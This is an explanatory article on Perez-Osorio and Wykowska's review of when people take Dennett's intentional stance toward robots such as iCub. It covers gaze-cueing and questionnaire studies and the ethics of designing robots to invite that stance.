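# Perez-Osorio and Wykowska on when people adopt the intentional stance toward robots

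## Dennett's three stances and what they mean for a robot

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described it in 1971, with a chess-playing computer as the main example, and psychologists have since used the idea to study how people make sense of robots. Jairo Perez-Osorio and Agnieszka Wykowska's *Adopting the intentional stance toward natural and artificial agents* (2020) reviews research on when people explain a robot's behaviour by what the robot believes and wants, and when they explain it by how engineers built it. This question about people is separate from whether the robot has a mind, though the two are easy to confuse.

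Both authors worked at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia (IIT) in Genoa. *Philosophical Psychology* published the review online in 2019 and in print in April 2020 (volume 33, issue 3, pages 369–395). CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, lists it among the publications of *Intentional stance for social attunement* (InStance), a project Wykowska led from 2017 to 2022 on a European Research Council Starting Grant of just under €1.5 million. "Social attunement" here means engaging the same mechanisms with a partner that people use with one another. Examples on the project's IIT page are attending to the same object as someone else and working out that one's own right is the left of the person opposite. According to the project's final report on CORDIS, it included more than 80 experiments with over 2,800 participants. Many of the experiments appeared after the review,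 which dates from the project's first half.

### The stances and their steps

Dennett set out the stances in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and explained more fully how the third one works in *True Believers* (1981), which he reprinted in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A chemist does this with an exotic material, and so does a cook who knows what will happen to a pot on the burner. The method always works in principle, but it often requires far too much information to be practical.

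Someone who takes the design stance ignores a thing's physical details and assumes it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can glance at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction is no longer reliable, and only physics can be used to predict what the clock will do. Dennett extends the design stance to hearts, kidneys and plants, which have functions although nobody designed them.

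The first of the intentional stance's four steps is deciding to treat the thing as a rational agent. The other steps can't produce a prediction without this one, because an agent that might act irrationally given its beliefs could do anything. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward if the thing behaves less rationally than expected.

Second, the predictor works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a working rule, Dennett credits the agent with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually includes some true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he seems to see one.

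Third, the predictor attributes desires to the agent, again the ones it ought to have. For people, these start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever they believe is the best means to those ends. Finally, the predictor uses these beliefs and desires to predict what the agent will do. For example, if a mouse sees a cat at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right, the predictor can conclude, without knowing anything about mouse brains, that it will go right because it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat.

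The middle steps depend heavily on the word "ought", which philosophers dispute. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), would keep the idea of an intentional system but drop the idealised rationality. The procedure is also circular, as Dennett admits. A man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and the evidence that he wants to stay dry depends on what he believes. With living things, the needs of survival help an observer work out what they want. A robot has no such needs, so the observer must rely on what it seems to be for, which may be far from obvious with a general-purpose humanoid.

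### Why a chess player changes stance

In principle, a player could use the physical stance to predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the energy through its circuits. Dennett calls this a pointless and herculean labour. But the physical stance assumes almost nothing about the machine, and it is the only one of the three stances that can predict a breakdown, such as a computer failing to respond because it isn't plugged in.

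A player who moves to the design stance reads the program and follows its instructions by hand. She no longer has to consider what the circuits are made of, which saves her an enormous amount of work. But she has to assume that every part works as designed, and a single faulty component can make her prediction wrong.

By 1971, Dennett wrote, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. A player can still ask which move would be best, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and what the computer has registered about the board. This takes no knowledge of the program, but the player must now assume that the design is good as well as intact. Her prediction will be wrong if the program has a weakness or if she misjudges what information it has. Some positions have no single best move, and in others she may not be good enough at chess to find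 it. In his later essay, Dennett adds that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the stance lets a player narrow the options even when she cannot predict the exact move.

So with each change of stance, the player needs to know less about the machine but has to make another assumption. Dennett regards the choice of stance as purely practical. An opponent does best with the intentional stance, someone improving the program with the design stance, and a repairer with the physical stance. One person can take all three toward the same machine without contradicting herself. The player can also refuse to take the intentional stance toward the machine and, as Dennett puts it, "accept its checkmates".

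Dennett's argument concerns when the intentional stance is useful for predicting behavior. It leaves mostly open the empirical question of when people actually adopt the stance toward a machine. Someone might adopt it out of habit, or because the machine has a face, even where it gives poor predictions.

### A robot reaches for a glass

On the IIT page, the InStance researchers explain the intentional stance with the example of a person who looks at a glass of water and stretches out an arm. An onlooker assumes that the person is thirsty, believes that water will help and intends to drink. Thirst is no longer a plausible desire if the person is replaced by a humanoid robot, such as iCub, the child-sized robot in most of Wykowska's studies, and a woman with a cough sits across the table. The onlooker can still predict what the robot will do next in any of three ways.

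From the physical stance, she would need to know the weight of the arm, the torque of the motors, the charge in the battery and the friction between the fingers and the glass. She might then predict that the hand will reach the glass in about a second, close with a certain force, and let the glass slip if its outside is wet.

From the design stance, she supposes that the robot has a grasping routine in which cameras locate an object, the arm moves to it, and the fingers close until a sensor registers contact. She predicts that the robot will grip the glass, lift it to a set height and stop, and that it would do the same if the glass were empty or the woman had left the room.

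From the intentional stance, she reasons that the robot has heard the coughing, wants to help and believes there is water in the glass. It will therefore keep the glass upright and hold it out to the woman. If the woman changes seats, the arm will follow her. If the glass turns out to be empty, the robot will look for water elsewhere or give up.

All three stances predict that the hand will go to the glass, so the reach alone doesn't show which stance is best. Their predictions differ only when something changes, and which one then does best depends on the robot. If the robot runs one fixed routine, the design prediction is right and the intentional one leads the onlooker to wait for an offer that never comes. If its software tracks the woman and plans again when she moves, few onlookers know enough to predict its behaviour as accurately from its design. The engineers may well use both stances.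 Dennett describes research in artificial intelligence as starting from a problem in intentional terms, such as getting the computer to consider the right information, and ending with a solution in design terms.

People are rarely unsure which stance to take toward household machines. When a coffee machine stops pouring, to use an example from the project's final report, nobody concludes that it is being mean. Elef Schellen and Wykowska, in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (2019), regard social robots as ambiguous. In their view, these robots have no beliefs or desires in the everyday sense, but programmers can make them act as if they did, and the interaction may go better if users treat them that way.

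### What the stance commits an observer to

An onlooker can predict the robot's behavior from its wish to help without believing that it has wishes. Dennett made the same point about the chess computer, since a player makes the same calculation whether he speaks of its beliefs and desires or of its information store and goal specifications. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), a companion paper by Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, including Perez-Osorio and Wykowska, likewise suggests that people may only treat robots as if they had mental states, without attributing any to them. Edoardo Datteri's *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025) also reads Dennett this way, and points out that few experiments on human–robot interaction set out to study whether people believe that robots have minds. Evidence that people take the intentional stance does not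 show whether they hold that belief.

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour, and that having beliefs involves nothing more. A system believes that the glass is full if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief. He therefore sees no point in first separating real believers from things we merely find it useful to treat as if they had beliefs.

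This seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett concedes that a lectern behaves just like an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answers that attributing these states to the lectern yields no new prediction, since everyone already knew it would stay put. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate. One could attribute half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler to it, but the same device, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank, so very little makes its states beliefs about heat. As it gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations fit.

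Another worry is that belief then depends on the observer. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would have no use for the intentional stance, and from their point of view people might have no beliefs either. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements, and the market would react in the same way. Someone who predicted the exact movements without seeing this would have missed the pattern. People can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

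The intentional stance does not require beliefs to exist as separate items inside the system. Stich illustrates this with Dennett's example of two robots that both act like a woman called Mary. One copies her inner processes, and the other produces the same actions with a quite different program. We can predict what either robot will do equally well by attributing Mary's beliefs to it.

By Dennett's standard, a robot with a single scripted grasp has little more claim to beliefs than the thermostat, while one that could find a glass, notice who needs it and cope with an empty jug would have a much better claim. Onlookers' reactions do not settle whether either robot has beliefs. A person may predict iCub's behavior by attributing beliefs to it but deny, when asked, that it has any, and on Dennett's view that denial could be right or wrong.

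### Anthropomorphism and theory of mind

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of any human trait to something that is not human, is broader than the intentional stance. Someone who finds a robot shy or gives it a sex is anthropomorphising it, but may have no view about what it will do next. Marchesi and colleagues limit the intentional stance to predicting and explaining behaviour by mental states. Schellen and Wykowska accept that taking this stance toward a robot is certainly a kind of anthropomorphism. Dennett thought it an innocent kind, because an observer who applied it to creatures on a distant planet would carry over only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and would not have to suppose that the creatures shared any human pleasures or foibles.

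Theory of mind is the capacity to understand that others have mental states that may differ from one's own and may be false. Psychologists often test it in children with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. A child with a theory of mind says the basket, since Sally did not see the move. Younger children tend to say the box.

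Marchesi and colleagues argue that someone can fail this test and still take the intentional stance. A child might reason that Sally wants her marble, thinks it is in the box and will therefore look there. This child explains Sally's behaviour by a desire and a belief, but gives her the wrong belief. Dennett's rule for the second step allows only truths that Sally's own experience has made available, and the child has skipped that part. Marchesi and colleagues conclude that, toward other people, the stance is necessary for theory of mind but not sufficient. The wrong answer does not prove that a child took the stance, because a child who points to the box may just be reporting where the marble is.

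The difference affects how to test people's view of a robot. Suppose someone moves the glass while iCub faces the wall. An onlooker who attributes a false belief to the robot predicts that it will reach for the old place, and so does one who assumes that it has stored the old coordinates. A false-belief question cannot distinguish these two views, so a test of the intentional stance has to offer a mechanical explanation as the alternative, as Marchesi and colleagues do in their InStance questionnaire.

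## The paper's argument that the intentional stance supports social attunement

Perez-Osorio and Wykowska propose that people may engage with a robot much as they engage with one another if they take the intentional stance toward it. Their review comes to robots only after philosophy, child development and culture, and the proposal depends on what they claim along the way:

1. People predict one another's behaviour by referring to mental states such as beliefs and intentions. The authors take this from existing work in philosophy and psychology.
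2. The habit develops over the life span. Here too they are reviewing other people's findings.
3. Cultural norms rest on the habit. This is an interpretation of the literature, and no single experiment establishes it.
4. People can extend the habit to artificial agents, including humanoid robots. Experiments support this for some people in some situations.
5. Where people do extend it, the stance may be pivotal for social attunement. This is the authors' own proposal.

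Someone could accept that people can adopt the intentional stance toward robots and still doubt that doing so affects social attunement. For example, a user might explain a robot's reach by saying it wants to help, yet pay no attention to where it is looking. The claim that the stance supports attunement therefore needs its own evidence.

### What infants expect of a moving ball

The best-known evidence that the habit starts early comes from *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), by György Gergely and colleagues. They showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small ball approached a larger one by jumping over a block between them, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. Another group watched the same jump with the block out of the way.

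The researchers then removed the block and showed the infants two scenes. In one, the ball made its usual jump, now over empty space. In the other, it went straight to its goal. The infants who had watched the ball clear the block looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was new to them and infants tend to look longer at what is new. This suggests that the jump surprised them, apparently because they expected the ball to take the shortest path available. The infants who had never seen a reason for the jump did not show this preference.

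This is good evidence that infants take the first of Dennett's steps, assuming that an agent acts rationally, but weaker evidence that they attribute beliefs and desires. An infant can work out the sensible path from the ball's goal and the layout of the scene, without attributing any belief about the block to the ball. Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra later made this point and called the simpler kind of reasoning the teleological stance. If they are right, one-year-olds have a forerunner of the intentional stance and start attributing beliefs later.

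The ball had no face or limbs, which suggests that people can expect rational action from an agent that doesn't look human. This supports the claim that they can extend the stance to robots. Adults also describe moving shapes in mental terms, but Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, caution that they may only be borrowing the vocabulary, like someone who complains that the computer "did not want to start", or may take the shapes to represent people. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, similarly distinguishes saying that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen from expecting it to act rationally on its beliefs and desires.

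*Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) makes the more general objection that it is a mistake to apply any single theory of human mindreading to robots, because how people read minds depends on their goals, on stereotypes and on the situation. This doesn't refute the claim that people can take the intentional stance toward a robot, but it counts against assuming that whatever holds between two people will hold between a person and a machine.

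### Norms and cultural differences

Perez-Osorio and Wykowska regard cultural norms as grounded in the intentional stance. This is plausible. Someone who treads on a stranger's foot by accident owes an apology, but doing it on purpose is worse, so an onlooker can't apply the norm without a view of what the person intended. Lying and promising also make little sense without beliefs and intentions. But the robot proposal doesn't depend much on this claim, because people could follow a robot's gaze even if norms had some other basis.

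Even if norms everywhere depend on reading intentions, people in some cultures may attribute intentions to machines more readily than people in others. In *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) call such a difference plausible but speculative, and say the role of culture in social cognition is unsettled. They ran two experiments with iCub in Genoa and repeated them with another iCub in Singapore. One tested whether people follow the robot's gaze, and the other tested whether human-like behaviour makes people more likely to adopt the intentional stance. The main results held in both places.

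The researchers kept the robot's behaviour identical in the two countries to test whether the experiments would replicate. A robot with local gestures and habits of eye contact might have produced a difference between them. Nationality may also be too crude a measure. In 2021 the IIT researchers Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska reported their result in the title of a paper, *Cultural values, but not nationality, predict social inclusion of robots*.

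### Following a robot's gaze

The IIT project page explains how the stance might lead to attunement. When a person points at something, an onlooker looks because she assumes the person wants to show her something. She may not look if a machine's arm points the same way, because she doesn't think the machine wants to show her anything.

Wiese and colleagues tested this idea with gaze instead of pointing. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of a screen, which showed a photograph of either a woman or EDDIE, a robot from the Technical University of Munich. The eyes in the photograph then turned left or right or stayed straight. In the first experiment, an F or a T appeared on one side half a second later, and participants pressed a key to report which letter it was. The letter was equally likely to appear on either side, whichever way the eyes had turned, so following the gaze gave no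 advantage.

People follow gaze anyway, and respond faster when the letter appears where the face is looking. The gaze-cueing effect is how much longer they take to respond when the letter appears on the other side. Among the 23 participants analyzed, the effect was 14 milliseconds for the human face and 5 for the robot.

That could simply be because EDDIE looks less human. In a second experiment, Wiese and colleagues therefore kept the photographs and changed the instructions. They randomly assigned 48 people to two groups. They told one group that it would see a human and a robot with human-controlled eyes. They told the other that it would see a human-like mannequin and a robot.

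| Face in the photograph | What the researchers told participants it was | Gaze-cueing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | A human (first experiment) | 14 ms |
| EDDIE | A robot (first experiment) | 5 ms |
| Woman | A human | 14 ms |
| EDDIE | A robot under human control | 15 ms |
| Woman | A mannequin | 4 ms |
| EDDIE | A robot | 4 ms |

The effect depended on the instruction and hardly on the face. A third experiment, in which participants reported the letter's location instead of its identity, gave the same pattern. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this is fairly strong evidence that beliefs about an agent can change how much attention people pay to its gaze. The change is small, about 10 milliseconds in responses of around 450 milliseconds, but a large change would be surprising in such a simple task.

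The experiment's support for the proposal about robots is less clear. Telling participants who controls the eyes does not guarantee that they take a particular stance. If they did take the intentional stance, they may have taken it toward the human operator and so followed a person's gaze through a robot's face, whereas Perez-Osorio and Wykowska are interested in robots that people treat as agents in their own right. The experiment also used only photographs, with no interaction.

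Brain recordings give partial support. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes a follow-up in which Wykowska and colleagues measured electrical activity at the scalp. When participants believed that a human controlled the gaze, their brain response to a letter differed within 100 to 140 milliseconds depending on whether the gaze had pointed to it. This is too early for deliberate thought, so the belief seems to have changed how participants processed what they saw.

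In *Believing androids*, Özdem, Wiese and colleagues (2017) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, while participants watched a robot move its eyes toward or away from the place where a stimulus was about to appear. The researchers told participants either that a human controlled the eye movements or that they were preprogrammed. As expected, misleading gaze slowed participants down and increased brain activity. The increase was larger when participants believed a human was in control, and this extra activity was in the temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain on both sides.

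But the belief did not reliably affect response times, though it had in the study by Wiese and colleagues. The temporoparietal junction is active both when people think about other minds and when they redirect their attention after a misleading cue, so the activity Özdem and colleagues recorded there may reflect more thought about the operator's intentions, more effort to recover from the cue, or both.

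All these experiments contrast a human with a machine, so they can't separate the belief that something is human from the belief that it has intentions. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, separated the two in a brain-imaging study of people playing against an opponent. The opponent was either a human or a computer, and either responded actively or followed a script. Participants engaged the brain's network for thinking about minds when they saw the opponent as intentional, whether it was a human or a computer. This supports Perez-Osorio and Wykowska's argument because it suggests that a machine can trigger these processes without a hidden human operator.

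Attention to gaze is only one part of social attunement. In research on economic games that Schellen and Wykowska review, people cooperated less readily in a prisoner's dilemma when they thought their partner was a computer. They also did not punish the computer in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People's beliefs about their partner changed their deliberate choices, but the intentional stance may not explain the change, because a player may think a computer has goals and still see no point in punishing it.

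### Cause or consequence

Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues came closer to the situation the review describes in *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention When Interacting With a Humanoid Robot* (2025), which used a robot in the room and no story about a human controller. The 2023 preprint had a blunter title, *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention*.

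The background is a series of experiments by Kyveli Kompatsiari and colleagues, which Marchesi and colleagues summarise in a 2024 paper. iCub sat between two screens, facing the participant. At the start of each trial it either looked the participant in the eye or looked away. It then turned its head and eyes toward one of the screens, and a letter appeared on one screen or the other. Eye contact made the gaze-cueing effect stronger. People seemed to follow the robot's gaze mainly when it had first looked them in the eye, much as they might with another person.

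In the new study, the researchers had participants share a familiar situation with iCub before the gaze task, intending to make them more likely to adopt the intentional stance. This time, according to the preprint, the cueing effect appeared whether iCub had made eye contact or avoided it. The researchers suggest that people who saw the robot as an intentional agent took both kinds of gaze as deliberate signals.

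The result partly fits the proposal, since participants followed the robot's gaze in a condition where earlier participants had not. But they also became less sensitive to whether the robot had made eye contact, which is itself a social signal. This may be why the first title mentioned interference. The stance may change which signals people respond to, rather than simply increasing attunement.

Time spent with iCub could instead have affected attention directly, for instance by making the robot more familiar. Marchesi and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that gaze cueing also occurs regardless of eye contact when iCub's face appears only as a picture on a screen. Nobody takes this to mean that people find a picture more intentional than the robot itself, so the same pattern can arise without the intentional stance. The researchers also compare their results with those of earlier experiments.

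Interaction with a robot also affects the stance people take toward it, which is a problem for the argument's order of cause and effect. In an experiment that Marchesi and colleagues repeated in Singapore, participants watched films with iCub. For some, the robot said hello, made eye contact, laughed at funny scenes and acted worried at frightening ones. For others, it calibrated its motors beforehand and reacted to the films with beeps. InStance scores, which measure how far people prefer mentalistic descriptions of the robot, rose after the human-like session and did not change after the mechanical one.

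In *Factors influencing the adoption of the intentional stance* (2024), Abubshait, Belkaid and colleagues use results of this kind to argue that people become more likely to take the intentional stance when an interaction creates a bond or social attunement with the robot. The bond may give people the impression that the robot is "like me" and therefore also an intentional agent. They suggest that it can form when people believe they share an experience with the robot, such as watching a film together, or when they believe they also share a goal with it. Perez-Osorio co-wrote this paper, so he has now argued both that the intentional stance supports social attunement and that social attunement makes the stance more likely.

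The two arguments are compatible. In the review, attunement means mechanisms such as joint attention, while Abubshait and colleagues also mean something closer to a bond. A robot that laughs at the right moment could lead a viewer to attribute amusement to it. She might then follow its gaze more readily, notice more of its fitting reactions, and attribute more mental states to it.

But some attunement seems not to need the stance. Wiese and colleagues cite evidence that infants follow the gaze of a human face at three months, well before the age at which Gergely and colleagues tested for expectations of rational action. In Wiese and colleagues' own experiments, people still followed the gaze slightly when they believed they were looking at a mannequin or a machine. Most likely, a basic tendency to follow eyes comes first, and beliefs about the agent then strengthen or redirect it. That would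 make the stance one influence on attunement, and perhaps not the pivotal one, which is a weaker claim than the review makes. To test the review's stronger claim, researchers would need to vary the stance while keeping the amount and friendliness of the interaction the same, or check whether the people whose InStance scores rise most are also the ones whose attention changes.

### Whether designers should invite the stance

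The review closes with the ethics of building robots toward which people take the intentional stance. If the proposal is even partly right, a designer who makes a robot seem to have intentions gains some influence over what its users attend to. The brain recordings suggest that part of this influence acts before users have time to reflect. It could help a care robot direct a patient's attention to her medicine, or a sales robot direct a customer's to the most expensive item. *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* points out that robots capable of deception and psychological manipulation already exist. A user who assumes that a robot wants to help her may be less likely to notice that it serves someone else.

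Guglielmo Papagni and Sabine Koeszegi, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance* (2021), nevertheless defend inviting people to adopt the stance. They argue that people without technical training have no other way to cope with complex artificial agents in daily life. Papagni and Koeszegi consider the invitation ethical as long as the agent's design and functions are transparent, so that users know beforehand what they are dealing with.

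This condition could reduce the benefit. When Wiese and colleagues told participants that a face belonged to a machine, the gaze-cueing effect fell to about a third of its size. If disclosure generally has this effect, labeling a robot honestly would remove much of the attunement designers hoped to gain. The film experiment is more encouraging, since people could see that iCub was a robot and their InStance scores still rose. But iCub's conversation before the films relied on a hidden human operator, a common laboratory method known as Wizard of Oz. A company that sold such a robot without mentioning the operator would fail Papagni and Koeszegi's test.

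## Which stance comes first, and what makes people switch

Perez-Osorio and Wykowska's proposal about attunement requires only that people can take the intentional stance toward a robot, whether or not it comes first. Marchesi and colleagues make the more definite claims about defaults and switching in their 2019 companion study.

Those claims seem to conflict. Marchesi and colleagues call the intentional stance effortless for humans and suggest that it might be a "useful or default way" to explain a robot's behaviour. After giving their results in the same paper, they speculate that people are more prone to take the design stance toward robots. The InStance project's summary on CORDIS also starts from the premise that people think artificial agents have no mental states.

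Part of the trouble is that "default" can mean the response that comes quickest, the one people give most often, or the one they fall back on when they don't know how a thing was designed. These can be different responses. For example, a Londoner crossing a road in Paris may glance right first out of habit but still end up looking left nearly every time.

Three claims about which stance comes first need separate evidence. The claim that the intentional stance is effortless is about people's quickest response, while the claim that people lean toward the design stance is about their most frequent one. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2024) call the intentional stance the default for people who know little about how a human-looking system works, meaning the stance they fall back on.

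### The switching rule

Marchesi and colleagues think people can drop whichever stance they adopt first. Someone who notices that predictions from the intentional stance are poor can switch to the design stance or even the physical one. People are free to choose, and their choice may depend on the context, since "it is a matter of which explanation works best".

Perez-Osorio and Wykowska illustrate the switch with a smartphone. When it beeps, its owner takes the design stance and understands the beep as the noise phones make when a message arrives. When Siri, Apple's voice assistant, gives her a wrong answer, she may switch to the intentional stance and ask it why it is so stupid.

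The example doesn't fit the rule very well. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the agent is rational, and a wrong answer is a reason to doubt its rationality. On Dennett's account, a malfunction would normally lead the owner to take the design or physical stance instead. She could better predict Siri's next answer by supposing that it mishears certain names. Calling the phone stupid may relieve her frustration, but it hardly helps her predict anything. People may therefore change stance for reasons other than predictive success.

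A direct test of the rule would have people make predictions, let them see the predictions fail, and check whether they then changed stance. The questionnaire studies only measure which kind of explanation people prefer and what changes that preference.

### What 106 people made of iCub

Marchesi and colleagues gave the InStance questionnaire online to 106 Italian speakers aged 18 to 72. The questionnaire has 34 stories, each with three photographs of iCub and a slider that runs from a mechanistic sentence to a mentalistic one. In an example that Schellen and Wykowska reproduce, iCub receives three coins and looks at them. The mentalistic explanation is that iCub thinks it deserves more, and the mechanistic one is that it is counting. The slider starts in the middle, and the researchers convert its final position to a score from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic).

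The mechanistic sentences seem to have been harder to write than the mentalistic ones. Fourteen philosophy graduates rated a first draft from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without seeing the pictures or knowing that the sentences were about a robot. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the midpoint. The researchers then rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs in the draft.

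The overall average in the study was 40.73, somewhat toward the mechanistic end. Averages for single stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Of the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 69.7% averaged below 50 and 30.3% averaged above it. The design stance was therefore the default toward iCub, in the sense that it was the most frequent response.

The people above 50 averaged only 58.27, and those below it averaged 34.19. Answers to individual stories were much more extreme, with many sliders pushed toward one end or the other. Many participants must therefore have explained iCub mechanically in one story and mentally in another, rather than dividing into two camps. This fits the puzzle Veit and Browning (2023) set out to resolve in *Social robots and the intentional stance* of why people treat social robots as mere designed artefacts yet willingly interact with them as if they were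 real agents.

Marchesi and colleagues tested whether the overall average differed from zero, to show that participants sometimes took the intentional stance. It differed overwhelmingly, but that is weak evidence, because the average would be zero only if every participant pushed the slider all the way to the mechanistic end for all 34 stories. Since no score can fall below zero, every careless or hesitant answer raises the average, and someone who moved the slider at random would score about 50. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.4 points, which puts the average more than six standard errors below 50. The stories that averaged 78 and 69 are better evidence of mentalistic explanation, because random answers would not produce them.

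The overall average also depends on which stories the researchers happened to write. Nine stories averaged above 50, and eight of those nine show one human with the robot. Grouping the published story averages by the number of people in the photographs gives this:

| People shown with iCub | Stories | Average score | Stories averaging above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 34.8 | 1 |
| One | 11 | 54.3 | 8 |
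| Two | 2 | 28.8 | 0 |

Marchesi and colleagues checked whether stories with the same number of humans grouped together. They used a principal-components analysis, which finds groups of questions that the same people tend to score high or low on. The three components they extracted accounted for only 30.34% of the variation, and the stories did not group this way. They concluded from this that the social and solitary stories did not differ.

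But the principal-components analysis looks at correlations between stories, while the table shows average scores. If adding a person to the scene raised every participant's score by 20 points, the averages would rise but the correlations would stay the same, so the analysis would not detect the effect. The presence of one human may well encourage mentalistic explanations. The table can't establish this either, because the stories also differ in what iCub does and in how the sentences describe it. When Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska developed a shorter version of the questionnaire in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (2021), they did find separate factors for stories in which iCub interacts with a human and stories in which it is alone.

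### Quick answers and frequent answers

The same three researchers later tested whether the intentional stance comes quickest. They reasoned that the brain network people use to think about others overlaps with one that is active at rest, so people may think in social terms by default, and switching to a mechanical explanation may take effort.

*Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) reports four experiments. In the first, 79 people saw the InStance stories with one description, either mentalistic or mechanistic, then saw the alternative and were asked whether they wanted to switch. People who first read the mentalistic description took about 155 milliseconds longer to abandon it than to keep it, while those who started with the mechanistic description took about equally long either way. People also switched from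 mechanistic to mentalistic about 370 milliseconds faster than the reverse. Yet they were no more likely to keep a mentalistic description than a mechanistic one.

The other experiments added a memory task, in which participants had to remember a simple or complex pattern of black and white squares. When people chose between the two descriptions side by side, the complex pattern increased the speed advantage of mentalistic answers. It also sped up mentalistic answers when people had to remember it while taking in the scene, but made no difference when they had to remember it later, while making their judgement. Spatola and colleagues conclude that the mentalistic interpretation starts automatically and that people can then override it.

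This would explain how people could adopt the intentional stance effortlessly and still favor the design stance on the questionnaire. But the mentalistic sentences may just be easier to read. Most people have more practice with "wants" and "thinks" than with sentences about calibration, and a slow response to an unfamiliar sentence is weak evidence about stances. Roselli and colleagues also describe a contrary result from a 2021 study that Perez-Osorio and Wykowska co-wrote. People chose mechanistic descriptions more often for a robot and mentalistic ones more often for a human, but for the robot they took about as long to choose either kind.

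### The computer as an opponent

Abu-Akel and colleagues' brain-imaging study hints that people may start with the intentional stance toward computers too. Earlier researchers had looked for the stance by comparing brain activity during games against a human and against a computer. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reviews several such games. In one, the researchers said the computer chose its moves at random, and in another, they said it followed simple predetermined rules. The computer opponent was therefore mindless as well as artificial. Abu-Akel and colleagues avoided this problem by having both human and computer opponents sometimes follow a script.

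Besides the shared response to intentional opponents, Abu-Akel and colleagues found that playing a human rather than a computer engaged a smaller part of the network for thinking about minds, mostly on the right side. They also found that activity in the left frontal pole, at the front of the brain, depended on the combination of opponent and behaviour. They suggest this region may have responded to violations of a default intentional stance toward humans and computers. On this reading, players expected either opponent to have intentions, and their brains reacted when the opponent turned out to be following a script.

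That is a lot to infer from one brain region, and the researchers only offer it as a possibility. The activity also depended on whether the opponent was human, which fits poorly with a default that covers both kinds of opponent.

The questionnaire result can stand even if they are right. In a game, the opponent has an obvious goal and the player benefits from anticipating its moves, much as in Dennett's chess example. Someone answering the questionnaire looks at photographs of iCub, has nothing to anticipate, and can take her time comparing two ready-made explanations. The brain scans may reflect an expectation that people bring to a contest, while the questionnaire records which explanation they prefer on reflection.

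### What knowledge of robots does

If people fall back on the intentional stance because they don't know how a robot works, those who know least should score highest on the questionnaire. In the 2019 study, the 89 people unfamiliar with robots averaged 41.50 and the 17 with some familiarity averaged 36.69, a difference too small to be reliable with so few people in the second group. More importantly, most of the unfamiliar people also leaned mechanistic. They may not have needed a fallback, since the questionnaire included a mechanical explanation they might never have thought of themselves.

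To compare people at the extremes, Roselli and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 12 roboticists, who had or were working toward doctorates, and 14 psychotherapists with a similar number of years of education. The therapists scored 51.9 on average and the roboticists 36.7. Before the questionnaire, the researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp while participants rested. Therapists showed more activity in the gamma range, a band of fast rhythms that other researchers have linked to thinking about minds. The groups did not differ in the slower beta range, although an earlier study had used beta activity to tell apart people inclined toward each stance.

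The study compared only 14 therapists with 12 roboticists. The researchers simulated 10,000 repetitions using the averages and spreads they had observed, and 66% gave a statistically significant difference. A repeat of the same size could therefore easily miss the effect, even if it is as large as it looked. The groups also differed in gender and age. All the therapists were women, 9 of the roboticists were men, and the therapists were on average about six years older. The roboticists also worked at IIT, iCub's home institute, and may have known this particular robot.

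The comparison also can't show whether knowledge of robots lowered one group's scores or training in psychotherapy raised the other's. In 2019, people unfamiliar with robots averaged 41.50, which is closer to the roboticists' average than to the therapists'. If the two samples are comparable, practice in thinking about minds may matter more than unfamiliarity with robots. In its final project report, IIT attributes the difference to both influences.

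A classroom experiment gave more direct evidence against the fallback idea. Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues, in *The role of prior exposure* (2023), gave Italian students aged 18 and 19 a 45-minute lecture on how robots work and what they are for. The students then watched two videos of a person watching films with iCub, one from that person's side and one showing the hidden experimenter who controlled the robot. They answered half of the questionnaire before the lecture and the other half afterwards.

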